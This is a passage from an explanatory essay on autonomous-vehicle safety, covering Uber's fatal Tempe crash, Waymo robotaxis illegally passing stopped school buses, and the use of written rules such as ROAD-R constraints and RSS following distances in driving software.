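The software also did not assign a crossing goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The NTSB says at one point that this is why the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Elsewhere it says that the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks, and could predict that they would cross if it labeled them consistently and measured their speed. The second description is more detailed and makes more technical sense. If it is right, the missing goal probably mattered less in this crash than the loss of tracking history, since the software never applied its pedestrian rules to her.

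### The delay before braking

Uber introduced the one-second wait because its software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and braking hard for them would have been dangerous. During the wait, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the software did not alert the operator that the wait had begun.

After the wait, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, although harder braking would have made the impact less severe. The software limited deceleration to 7 meters per second squared and the rate at which deceleration could increase to 5 meters per second cubed. Reaching full permitted braking therefore took up to 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left before impact when the software detected the emergency.

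Based on the recorded speeds, the SUV was about 73 feet from Herzberg at that point. If it had braked immediately but kept to both limits, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. After the crash, Uber raised the limit on the build-up to 20 meters per second cubed, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. So removing the wait would not have achieved much without also letting the brakes act faster. Predicting her path correctly several seconds earlier would have helped more than either change.

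### Learned labels and written rules

The NTSB does not describe how the classifier worked internally, although it mentions that companies use machine learning in developing such systems. The classifier was probably a trained network. If so, its changing labels support the modest claim that training does not guarantee that a system will recognize what is in front of it. People pushing bicycles at night may have been rare in the training data, but the investigators did not establish why the labels changed.

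Perception errors like these did not have to be fatal. Uber's engineers could have kept the tracking history when a label changed, and they later did. They also chose the goals for each label, the wait and the limits on braking. Those choices do not support an argument about machine learning, but they show that written rules can lack context too. The rule for bicycles, for example, did not allow for someone walking one across the road.

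The software was using what Cummings calls top-down reasoning, because it interpreted the sensor data using expectations about how vehicles and bicycles behave. Unlike the learned expectations in the Cruise crashes, these came at least partly from people. But they had the same weakness, because the software relied on them even when a few seconds of observation would have contradicted them.

The missing context was familiar to Uber, which trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, using motorized dummies on a closed course. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and the company's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. A brick pattern on the median beside the crash site looked like a footpath, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. Yet Uber's rules made no specific provision for jaywalkers. In a statement published with the report,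 Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, noted that over 70 percent of pedestrian deaths occur between intersections, away from crosswalks.

Arizona law prohibited Herzberg from crossing there, but a driver needs to predict what people will do as well as know what the law requires of them. The same is true of any system that uses formal driving rules. Arizona law also requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting pedestrians anywhere on the road.

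### How the Board ranked the causes

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and was looking down towards it for 34 percent of the time the SUV was moving on public roads. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it.

An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, according to the Board. Camera footage shows her only in the last two seconds, which makes the crash look harder to avoid than it was. At the same hour four days later, a police officer driving slowly towards the site could see a similarly dressed colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

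The Board also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing safety risks inadequately, supervising operators ineffectively, and lacking measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited as contributing factors Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight of testing by Arizona's transportation department.

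This ranking does not list the software's errors as separate causes. The Board expected an experimental system to make mistakes, so it held Uber responsible for failing to guard against them. That is a sensible way to investigate an accident, but the ranking therefore cannot show how much the software contributed to the crash. Any one of several changes might have saved Herzberg, including an attentive operator or a correct prediction of her path.

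Uber had removed several safeguards. About five months before the crash, it reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. Cruise still used two, according to Fortune (2019). Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. When they did, they found 18 operators breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

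The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the Board considered her distraction a typical effect of complacency. Such complacency is a problem for Cummings's remedy of significant human oversight. Uber relied on the operator to handle the emergencies that the software could not, but did little to make sure she was watching.

Volvo's collision warning and automatic brakes could also have helped, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its automatic brakes would have engaged 1.4 seconds before impact, avoiding the collision in 17 cases and slowing the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

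The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed. Thatcham Research, a British organization, ran a more independent test, recreating the crash on a closed course. A standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it. A system designed only to assist a driver may therefore have been safer in this situation than one designed to replace the driver, largely because the assistance system would brake hard at the last moment.

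### Uber's changes and its simulation

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its software kept an object's earlier positions even if the label changed, and it could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. The company had also removed the one-second wait and let the car brake hard to make an unavoidable crash less severe. It changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's safety systems could stay on, and it put a second person back in each car.

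Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a version of its software from September 2018. It reported that the new version correctly labeled Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact, which would have prevented the collision.

The result is encouraging, but it comes from Uber, which already knew what the software had to detect. It also does not show which change produced it. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the simulated version included other changes besides those to prediction and braking. Since the new software recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian, the simulation did not test whether keeping her tracking history would have been enough if the labels had continued to change. Uber could have tested this by changing only how the old software handled tracking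 history.

Uber also reported that removing the wait had not increased false alarms. But by then it was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, compared with up to 45 mph in Tempe, so the result is weak evidence of how often the software would brake unnecessarily on faster roads.

The Board recommended that Uber finish setting up a formal safety management system, which the company expected to take until 2024. Another developer has since bought the self-driving unit, and the recommendation was closed in April 2024, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

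### Keeping several hypotheses about an object

Uber's original software generated several possible paths for an object, but based them all on its current label. A safer approach is to keep several possible labels, with a probability for each, and combine the predictions:

$$P(\text{enters lane} \mid h) = \sum_k P(k \mid h)\, P(\text{enters lane} \mid k, h)$$

Here *k* is a possible kind of object and *h* is everything the sensors have recorded about the object since first detecting it. The first probability on the right is how likely the object is to be of kind *k*, and the second is how likely an object of that kind is to enter the car's lane.

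Suppose that a system considers an object 40 percent likely to be a vehicle, 35 percent likely to be a bicycle and 25 percent likely to be a pedestrian. The chance of entering the car's lane is 2 percent for a vehicle, 4 percent for a bicycle and 80 percent for a pedestrian. A system that commits to the most likely label would predict a 2 percent chance and might not slow down. Combining all three gives

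$$0.40 \times 0.02 + 0.35 \times 0.04 + 0.25 \times 0.80 \approx 0.22$$

A 22 percent chance of someone stepping in front of the car is a good reason to slow down, even though "pedestrian" is the least likely label. The combined prediction is also more stable. If new data made "bicycle" slightly more likely than "vehicle," a system that commits to one label would change its prediction, but the combined chance would remain about 22 percent.

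Keeping the history can also improve the labels. Suppose the object has moved sideways across part of the road, and that 1 percent of vehicles, 5 percent of bicycles and 50 percent of pedestrians in similar positions do this. Multiplying these figures by the original probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to 100 percent raises the probability of a pedestrian from 25 to 85 percent. Uber's software discarded this evidence each time it changed the label, when the evidence could have helped identify the object.

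Researchers have tested parts of this approach. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (2021) describes a forecasting model that uses the probabilities of all the labels, and compares it with a version that receives only the most likely one. For bicycles, using all the probabilities reduced the average error three seconds ahead from 1.23 to 1.13 meters, but slightly increased it one second ahead, from 0.32 to 0.33 meters. The safety argument depends less on this modest gain in average accuracy than on unusual cases in which the most likely label is wrong, and an average over ordinary traffic reveals little about those.

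*Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (2021), which cites the Tempe crash, deals with uncertainty about an object's position and motion. Its method adds a term to the training loss that encourages the model to account for this uncertainty, so that its predictions are no more confident than the sensor data justify. The paper leaves uncertainty about labels to future work.

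Considering several hypotheses cannot make up for a false assumption about the most important one. If engineers assumed that pedestrians away from a crosswalk had only a 2 percent chance of entering the lane, the combined chance in the example would fall from 22 percent to less than 3 percent. The system would then make a bad prediction even though it had considered the right label.

A cautious system will also slow down for many people who never step into the road, and each time it risks being hit from behind. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of those 25 followed unnecessary braking. But a system that predicts danger several seconds ahead can often respond by slowing gently, which gives the driver behind more time to react than an emergency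 stop would.

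## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses

Robotaxis run by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, have repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped for children, in some cases after first stopping. This problem differs from the one in Tempe, where Uber's software never identified the pedestrian for long enough to predict her path. Waymo changed its software in November 2025, but a year later federal investigators were asking why most of the incidents they knew about had happened after the change.

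### What a driver has to work out

An American school bus has flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm that swings out from the driver's side while children get on or off. Every state requires traffic in both directions to stop on a two-lane road without a median (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). States differ on four-lane roads and roads with medians. In Texas, drivers must stop completely and wait until the bus moves off (NewsNation, 2025, *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*).

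After detecting the bus, the software has to determine whether the red lights are on, even though a flashing light is dark in some camera frames, and whether the stop arm is out. It also has to determine whether the car and the bus are on the same undivided road, and what state law requires on such a road. It then has to keep the car stopped for as long as the signals are active. An empty lane is normally a good reason to drive on, but here a child may be standing out of sight in front of the bus.

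Human drivers also often pass stopped school buses illegally. Blad cites a survey-based estimate of 42 million violations a year. Vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses between 2014 and 2023, according to federal figures in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026).

### Atlanta, Austin and the recall

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car with no one at the wheel approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street in Atlanta. It stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and drove away along the other side, past the extended stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation on October 17 after seeing a media report. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025),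 NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

Every school bus in Austin has cameras that record passing cars, and the school district was already counting how often Waymo's cars passed stopped buses. On November 5, Waymo wrote to the district that software updates were in place. On November 20, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) reported 19 incidents that school year, about 1.5 a week, including five after Waymo's letter. In one of those five, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road when it drove past the bus. Waymo installed the update gradually between November 5 and 17, so some of the five may have involved cars still running the old software.

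The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed the update had already made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

On December 10, Waymo filed recall 25E084, which covered 3,067 vehicles. The recall formally recorded the update that Waymo had finished installing on November 17. It did not add a new repair, and nobody had to bring a car in.

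### Why the cars set off again

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to features that keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The features already existed, but a software release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. A car waiting for a school bus could then classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to make room. The November update prioritized waiting for the bus over getting out of its way.

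It makes sense for a car to make room for a city bus that is about to pull out from the curb. But Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of autonomous vehicles for about 30 years, points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that a school bus with its stop arm out isn't about to move, so there is no reason to make room for it. According to Waymo, the car detected the bus but misjudged what it was going to do, much as Uber's software predicted that a bicycle would follow its lane. Waymo does not say whether engineers wrote the priority features by hand or how the new prediction method works, so the failure cannot be blamed on learning alone.

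Koopman also objects that the explanation does not fit the videos, because many of the cars did not visibly slow down or stop. The footage NewsNation describes supports him. Some cars never stopped, some braked only once they were alongside the bus, and others stopped and then drove around it.

The counts also indicate that Waymo's explanation probably accounts for only some of the incidents. Waymo attributes 12 citations to the fault, all between September 25 and November 14, but Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by November 20. The comparison is inexact, because a violation does not always lead to a citation and a few of the 19 came after November 14. The cars that never slowed may have failed to recognize the signals, or failed to apply the law to the road they were on. Koopman speculates that Waymo had moved to end-to-end learning, in which a single trained system turns sensor data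 into a driving path, but he has no confirmation of this.

### Violations after the update

Austin's cameras recorded more Waymo cars in December, and the district's count reached 24 by mid-January 2026. The NTSB, which had investigated the Tempe crash, began its own inquiry that month. It later looked into another Austin incident, on March 25, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026).

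On November 6, 2026, NHTSA replaced its original investigation with a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a manufacturer's remedy worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) gives the query's number as RQ26006 and quotes the agency's finding that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025. NHTSA has not yet decided whether Waymo's update was inadequate or what caused the later incidents.

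"A majority" of the incidents could have come after the update even if it helped, because Waymo finished installing it only about three months into the school year and the period since then is much longer. In Austin, the total rose by five in the eight weeks after the district's letter. Two or three of those weeks were holidays, so the rate was a little under one incident per school week, compared with 1.5 before. Five incidents are too few for a precise comparison, but they are consistent with the update helping but not solving the problem.

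Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The lack of citations is encouraging, especially since Austin's buses all carry cameras, although the period includes the summer holidays. But a car can pass a stopped bus without Waymo being cited. Waymo found the first incident that it linked to the fault through its own monitoring, and received no citation for it. To show that the problem has gone away, Waymo would have to publish how many stopped school buses its cars meet and how many they pass.

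### The remote worker who answered no

Waymo's cars can send questions to a remote worker, often in another state, who answers them or gives advice but does not steer the car. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on January 12, 2026, in which this process went wrong.

At about 7:55 a.m., a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. The street has two through lanes in each direction, a turn lane, and no median. The bus had its red lights strobing and two stop arms out. It was daylight, the weather was clear, and the road was dry.

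1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for the bus. No other vehicle had done so yet.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it.
3. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed, in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right.
5. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No."
6. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

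Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers. Nobody was hurt.

The software stopped the car, flagged its uncertainty and referred the question to a person, as critics of learning systems usually recommend, but the person gave the wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet explained why. The image may have been poor, or the worker may have seen other cars passing and concluded that nobody needed to stop. The human backup in Tempe was not looking, but this worker was available and answered the question, so attentiveness alone does not make human oversight reliable.

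Letting a single answer decide whether a car proceeds was also a design choice. Suppose that Waymo's cars ask workers whether 1,000 stopped buses have active signals, that 700 of them do, and that the workers answer correctly 98 percent of the time. They will wrongly say no for 14 of the 700 and rightly say no for 294 of the other 300. If every car that receives a no proceeds, 14 of those 308 cars, or nearly 5 percent, will illegally pass a bus, even though the workers are wrong only 2 percent of the time. A wrong no could kill a child, whereas a wrong yes only makes the passengers wait briefly.

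A second opinion would help if the second worker's mistakes were independent of the first's. Two workers who each had a 2 percent error rate would then both say no to an active bus in only about 0.3 cases out of the 700, on average. But if they look at the same unclear picture, they will often make the same mistake. A more reliable rule would be to ignore a no while the car's cameras detect a stop arm or a flashing light.

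This incident gives little support to either side of the argument about learning. A human made the final mistake, but the car had to request human help with a bus that had strobing lights and two extended arms in clear daylight, which suggests that its perception was weaker than it should have been. NHTSA had already asked Waymo, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), for the criteria that cars and remote workers use to decide whether a car may pass a stopped school bus.

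### How human drivers compare

Five human drivers broke the law on East Oltorf Street within a few moments. Over the school year, Austin's police had issued more than 7,000 violations for passing stopped school buses, compared with 24 for Waymo. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the school district's police, argued to FOX 7 Austin that the comparison was less favorable to Waymo than it looked, because about 98 percent of the people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second.

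That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Koopman estimates that about 1 percent of human drivers in the area had been caught. If so, nearly 99 percent of the drivers caught once would have avoided a second violation that semester even if they had learned nothing from the first.

Koopman offers a better comparison. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin, so its 24 violations amount to about 12 for every 100 cars, compared with about 1 for every 100 cars with human drivers. But robotaxis spend much more of the day on the road. By NHTSA's figures from October 2025, about 2,000 Waymo cars drove two million miles a week, or 1,000 miles each. That is more than four times what a typical American car covers, so the gap would shrink from about twelvefold per car to between two and three times per mile. This estimate is rough because it ignores how many of the miles were driven near schools when school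 buses were running.

The most important measure is the number of violations per stopped bus. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each of its cars had encountered. Mauricio Peña, the company's chief safety officer, has said that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week and that he is confident they do better than people. Without a violation rate, nobody outside the company can check whether they do.

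A robotaxi company should easily do better than human drivers at not repeating violations, because Waymo can correct every car with one update, whereas Austin has to correct its drivers one at a time. Repeated violations after an update are therefore more worrying than the same number of violations by 24 unrelated drivers.

### Collecting more examples of flashing lights

*Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson) reports that Waymo met with the Austin district in December 2025 to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions." Peña told senators in February that this work was continuing (Medill on the Hill, *Tesla, Waymo execs testify in Senate's self-driving vehicles debate*, 2026). The idea, as with the beach pictures in the slippery-road example, is to train the model on more varied data, such as bus lights in low sun or rain.

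Cummings's objection that this kind of remedy never ends is not very convincing for school bus lights. School buses are among the most standardized vehicles on the road, and their signals vary in a limited number of ways. Waymo's cars also encounter many school buses, so examples are not scarce.

Progress is also fairly quick to measure. By the same 3/*N* rule as for deaths, a fleet would have to meet 30,000 stopped buses without illegally passing one to show that its rate of illegal passes is below one in 10,000. At 3,000 buses a week, that would take ten weeks of school.

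Unfamiliar light patterns may not have been the main cause of the failures. On January 12 the light was good and both stop arms were out. In the fault Waymo described in its recall, the car had already stopped for the bus and then drove on. More pictures of lights would help a car recognize the signals, but not decide how long to wait, whether the road layout exempts it, or what to do when a remote worker contradicts its camera data. Waymo would need recordings of whole encounters, with the correct response to each, to train the car to make those decisions.

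Waymo would also have to keep the recordings as a permanent test. A release that changed how its cars predict other road users also changed what they did at school buses, apparently without Waymo noticing beforehand. In a blog post on its safety methods, Waymo (2026) says that replaying recorded traffic is not enough and that it also uses closed-loop simulation, in which the simulated situation responds to what the car does. Waymo could use this to run every new release through thousands of bus stops and check whether the car ever leaves early. This testing would also be ongoing, but it is ordinary maintenance and does not require an endless supply of new kinds of bus.

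Cummings's objection is stronger when applied to everything a car might meet. In June 2026 Waymo recalled its software over construction zones. In November, California barred its cars from freeways because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, and the company suspended freeway driving nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports two more recalls that month, one for cars that may keep driving in closed freeway lanes and one for cars that respond wrongly to people directing traffic. The second followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Data on school bus lights would not have helped with any of these problems. Wendy Ju, a professor at Cornell Tech, told The Verge (2026) that it is hard to know what to design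 for without some understanding of everything that might happen.

Even if the list of unusual situations is endless, the total harm they cause may be limited. If each kind of situation causes half as much harm as the one before it, fixing the worst ten would remove 99.9 percent of the harm, however long the list. If the harm is instead spread evenly over 10,000 kinds, fixing ten would remove only 0.1 percent. Waymo's recalls show that the list is long, but only the company's crash record can indicate the total harm.

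### Fewer crashes than people

In *Written Testimony* to the Senate, Peña (2026) said that by February 2026 Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human at the wheel. He claimed that, compared with human drivers, they were involved in one-tenth as many crashes that caused serious injury or death, one-twelfth as many that injured a pedestrian, and one-fifth as many that caused any injury.

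Waymo produced this comparison itself, using methods that it describes as peer-reviewed. It divides its crashes by its miles and compares the result with the rate for human drivers in the same cities, on the same types of road and in the same conditions. Without this matching, a robotaxi that never left quiet streets would look safe next to a national average. Waymo also worked with Swiss Re, a reinsurer, on a study of its first 25 million miles, which estimated 92 percent fewer insurance claims for bodily injury and 88 percent fewer for property damage. An insurer's involvement makes the result more credible, although the study was not independent of Waymo.

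A lower injury rate on this scale is hard to dismiss. But human drivers would have been involved in only about two deaths over the distance Waymo had driven, too few for a useful comparison. The average human driver is also a low standard. Peña himself attributes most road deaths to errors such as impairment, distraction and speeding, which a robotaxi avoids without understanding anything about school buses.

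Koopman's main criticism is that earlier versions of the software drove most of the miles, so the record may not predict how the current version behaves. The school bus fault supports this criticism. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025, so about half of the total predates the August release. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, or roughly 18 million miles. Even if it had doubled the crash rate during those weeks, Waymo's overall rate would have risen by less than 10 percent.

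### How a safer fleet can repeat an error

An overall injury rate adds up the contributions of many situations:

$$\text{injuries per mile} = \sum_s f_s\, h_s$$

Here *f_s* is how many times per mile a car meets situation *s*, and *h_s* is the chance of an injury each time. A situation that is rare or seldom leads to an injury adds almost nothing to the total, however badly the car handles it.

Suppose that cars meet one stopped school bus every 1,000 miles, that robotaxis illegally pass 1 percent of them and people 0.2 percent, and that one illegal pass in 10,000 injures a child. Elsewhere, robotaxis cause a fifth as many injuries:

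| Over 100 million miles | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries away from school buses | 500 | 100 |
| Stopped school buses met | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Illegal passes | 200 | 1,000 |
| Injuries at school buses | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| All injuries | 500.02 | 100.1 |

The robotaxis are five times as likely as human drivers to pass a stopped school bus, but they cause a fifth as many injuries overall. Waymo's claims about its crash record and the school district's claims about the buses could therefore both be correct.

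Waymo's statement that no collisions occurred is weak evidence that its cars passed the buses safely. With 42 million violations a year and 36 deaths in ten years, there is roughly one death for every 12 million violations. Almost any driver, careful or careless, could be expected to make two dozen passes without a collision. The figure also suggests that the passes added very little to the risk of death on Austin's roads. They matter mainly as evidence about Waymo's engineering, because they involved a clear and familiar law and continued after the company said it had fixed the problem.

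Koopman argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in every situation, rather than on average. His standard protects people who would otherwise bear a new risk for the benefit of others, such as children at a bus stop who never ride in a robotaxi. Taken literally, though, it could keep a fleet off the road because of one rare weakness, even if the fleet were much safer than human drivers overall.

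It can also be hard to decide what counts as the same situation. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that according to its model an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. That comparison starts when the child came into view, but a careful driver who noticed the school, the other children and the crossing guard might already have been going more slowly. Blad reports that NHTSA is examining how Waymo's cars are meant to behave in school zones at drop-off times.

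Koopman recommends treating school buses as outside the operational design domain until Waymo can show that its cars handle them. Waymo has done something similar with construction zones. In its recall report, Waymo (2026) says that it restricted freeway driving while it looked for the cause, and began to resume it only after it had started updating the software.

The Austin district's version of the idea would have taken Waymo's cars off the road for about eight hours every school day. If Waymo's crash figures are roughly right, and most of its passengers had switched to cars with human drivers, that could have caused more injuries than it prevented. Koopman's narrower suggestions are easier to defend. Waymo could route its cars around scheduled bus stops, which districts publish, or have them treat every stopped school bus as if children were getting on or off. The second rule would sometimes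 leave a robotaxi waiting behind an empty parked bus, and Waymo would need a way to get it moving again without depending on one remote worker's answer.

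## Adding traffic rules and language models to driving systems

Waymo's cars sometimes drove past school buses after detecting them, so driving software needs to act on what an object means as well as detect it. Developers can try to supply that meaning through written rules, or start from a model that has already learned from large amounts of text and images. Written rules can guarantee some aspects of a car's behavior, but only if its perception is correct. Language models provide much broader knowledge, but tests in 2026 suggest that the reasons they generate have little effect on where the car goes.

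Knowledge-augmented learning adds existing knowledge to a system that learns from examples. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll et al., 2022), a survey, lists laws of physics, databases of facts and typical behavior in traffic as possible sources. Developers use such knowledge mainly because some data are too expensive or unethical to collect, such as recordings of cars about to hit people. They can add the knowledge to the training loss, use it to generate extra examples, or check a finished model's outputs against it.

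### Requirements for a road scene

Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, added 243 written requirements to an existing collection of 22 driving videos, each about eight minutes long. Each road user and traffic light in the videos has a box around it and labels from a list of 41, which covers kinds of object (pedestrian, bus), actions (braking, crossing) and locations (pavement, junction). The requirements specify which labels can go together. For example, a traffic light cannot be red and green at once, and anything crossing must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024), which uses the same dataset, gives another example: a traffic light cannot turn left.

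The team kept only requirements that held for every box in the videos. They left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because real pedestrians sometimes don't. Uber's software in Tempe made a similar assumption and gave pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were at a crosswalk. Checking that assumption against labeled videos would have shown it was false if anyone in the videos jaywalked. Some of the human labels were wrong, so the team also dropped at least one requirement that is obviously true, that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at the same time.

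The 41 labels can be combined in about 2.2 trillion ways, but the requirements allow only about 5 million. The researchers trained six video-recognition networks without the requirements and counted a label as predicted if its score was above a threshold. At every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, more than 90 percent of the predictions broke at least one requirement. The more accurate networks did not reliably break fewer requirements. All six networks sometimes labeled a traffic light both red and green.

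The 90 percent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a prediction has to satisfy all 243 requirements. If a network satisfied each one 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, 91 percent of its predictions would still break at least one. Many violations were probably missing labels rather than contradictions. Two requirements are that every box has a label for the kind of object and that everything except a traffic light has a label for its location. A box with no labels breaks both, and most predictions broke about two requirements. A missing label is still an error, but a planner can detect it more easily than a wrong label.

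### Turning a requirement into a penalty

In logic, the requirement about traffic lights is

$$\neg \text{Red} \lor \neg \text{Green}$$

which means "not red or not green" and is false only if the light is both. A network gives each label a score between 0 and 1, so training needs a version of the requirement that a prediction can partly satisfy. If *p_R* and *p_G* are the scores for red and green, one version measures how well the prediction satisfies the requirement as

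$$t = 1 - p_R\, p_G$$

Giunchiglia and colleagues then added a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$L_{\Pi} = \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{243} \big(1 - t(r_i)\big)$$

Here *r_i* is a requirement and *α* sets the weight of the penalty. With scores of 0.9 for red and 0.6 for green, this requirement contributes 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, multiplied by *α*. Lowering the green score to 0.1 would reduce the product to 0.09, so training adjusts the network in that direction.

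The team tried two other versions. One uses the smaller of the two scores as the penalty, here 0.6. The other uses the amount by which their sum exceeds 1, here 0.5. The second version gives no penalty to a prediction of 0.5 for red and 0.4 for green, which is unsure but not contradictory, while the product version gives it a penalty of 0.2.

The penalty made most of the networks slightly more accurate, but it did not significantly reduce the number of predictions that broke a requirement. To guarantee that none did, the researchers had to correct the outputs afterwards. Each possible change to a label had a weight, and a program searched for the allowed combination of labels whose changes had the lowest total weight. This took a few thousandths of a second at most. When every change had the same weight, accuracy fell for all six networks. When the weights depended on the network's confidence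 in a label and its past accuracy with it, accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

The usual score for this task, out of 100, combines how many objects a network finds with how many of its detections are correct. The best network scored 30.78 without the requirements, 31.78 with the training penalty, and 31.81 with both the penalty and the correction. Across the six networks, the best method raised the score by 0.2 to 1.4 points. Some of that gain may be luck, because the researchers reported the best of several settings for each method.

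The correction makes a prediction consistent, but not necessarily true. In the example, the program would normally remove the green label because the network was less confident in it. If the light was actually green, the corrected output, "red," would be consistent but wrong. The planner might have used the contradiction in the original output as a sign of an error, so the software should record that it made a correction.

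### A formula for following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, applies written rules to a car's actions. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that develops driving systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted to reduce deaths to one per billion hours of driving, and calculated that demonstrating this on the road would take about 30 billion miles. Any change to the planning software would mean starting again. They therefore looked for rules that would let engineers prove a car would not cause a crash.

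In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) explains that each rule has two parts. The first is a condition the car can check now, such as a minimum distance. The second is a response, such as braking, that is guaranteed to avoid a collision if the car begins it while the condition still holds. A learned planner can control the car as long as the car meets the condition. When the car is about to violate it, a simpler program takes over and carries out the response, so engineers don't have to prove anything about the planner itself.

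For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum distance is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{u^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}\right), \qquad u = v_r + a\rho$$

The speeds of the rear and front cars are *v_r* and *v_f*. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at rate *B*. The rear car takes *ρ* seconds to respond, and in the worst case it is accelerating at rate *a* during that time, which raises its speed to *u*. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before braking. The third is the distance it then needs to stop, braking at the gentler rate *b*, and the last is the distance the front car travels before stopping.

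Hasuo gives example values of 0.3 seconds for the response time, 2 meters per second squared for acceleration, 4 for the rear car's braking and 8 for the front car's. At 30 meters per second, or about 67 mph, with both cars at the same speed, the minimum distance in meters is

$$9 + 0.09 + \frac{30.6^2}{8} - \frac{30^2}{16} \approx 70$$

The distance varies widely with the situation:

| Situation | Rear car (m/s) | Front car (m/s) | Rear car's braking (m/s²) | Minimum distance (m) |
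|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 30 | 30 | 4 | 70 |
| Stopped car on a freeway | 30 | 0 | 4 | 126 |
| City street | 15 | 15 | 4 | 21 |
| Icy city street | 15 | 15 | 1 | 112 |

The last row assumes that the front car might still brake at 8, for instance because it has reached a dry patch.

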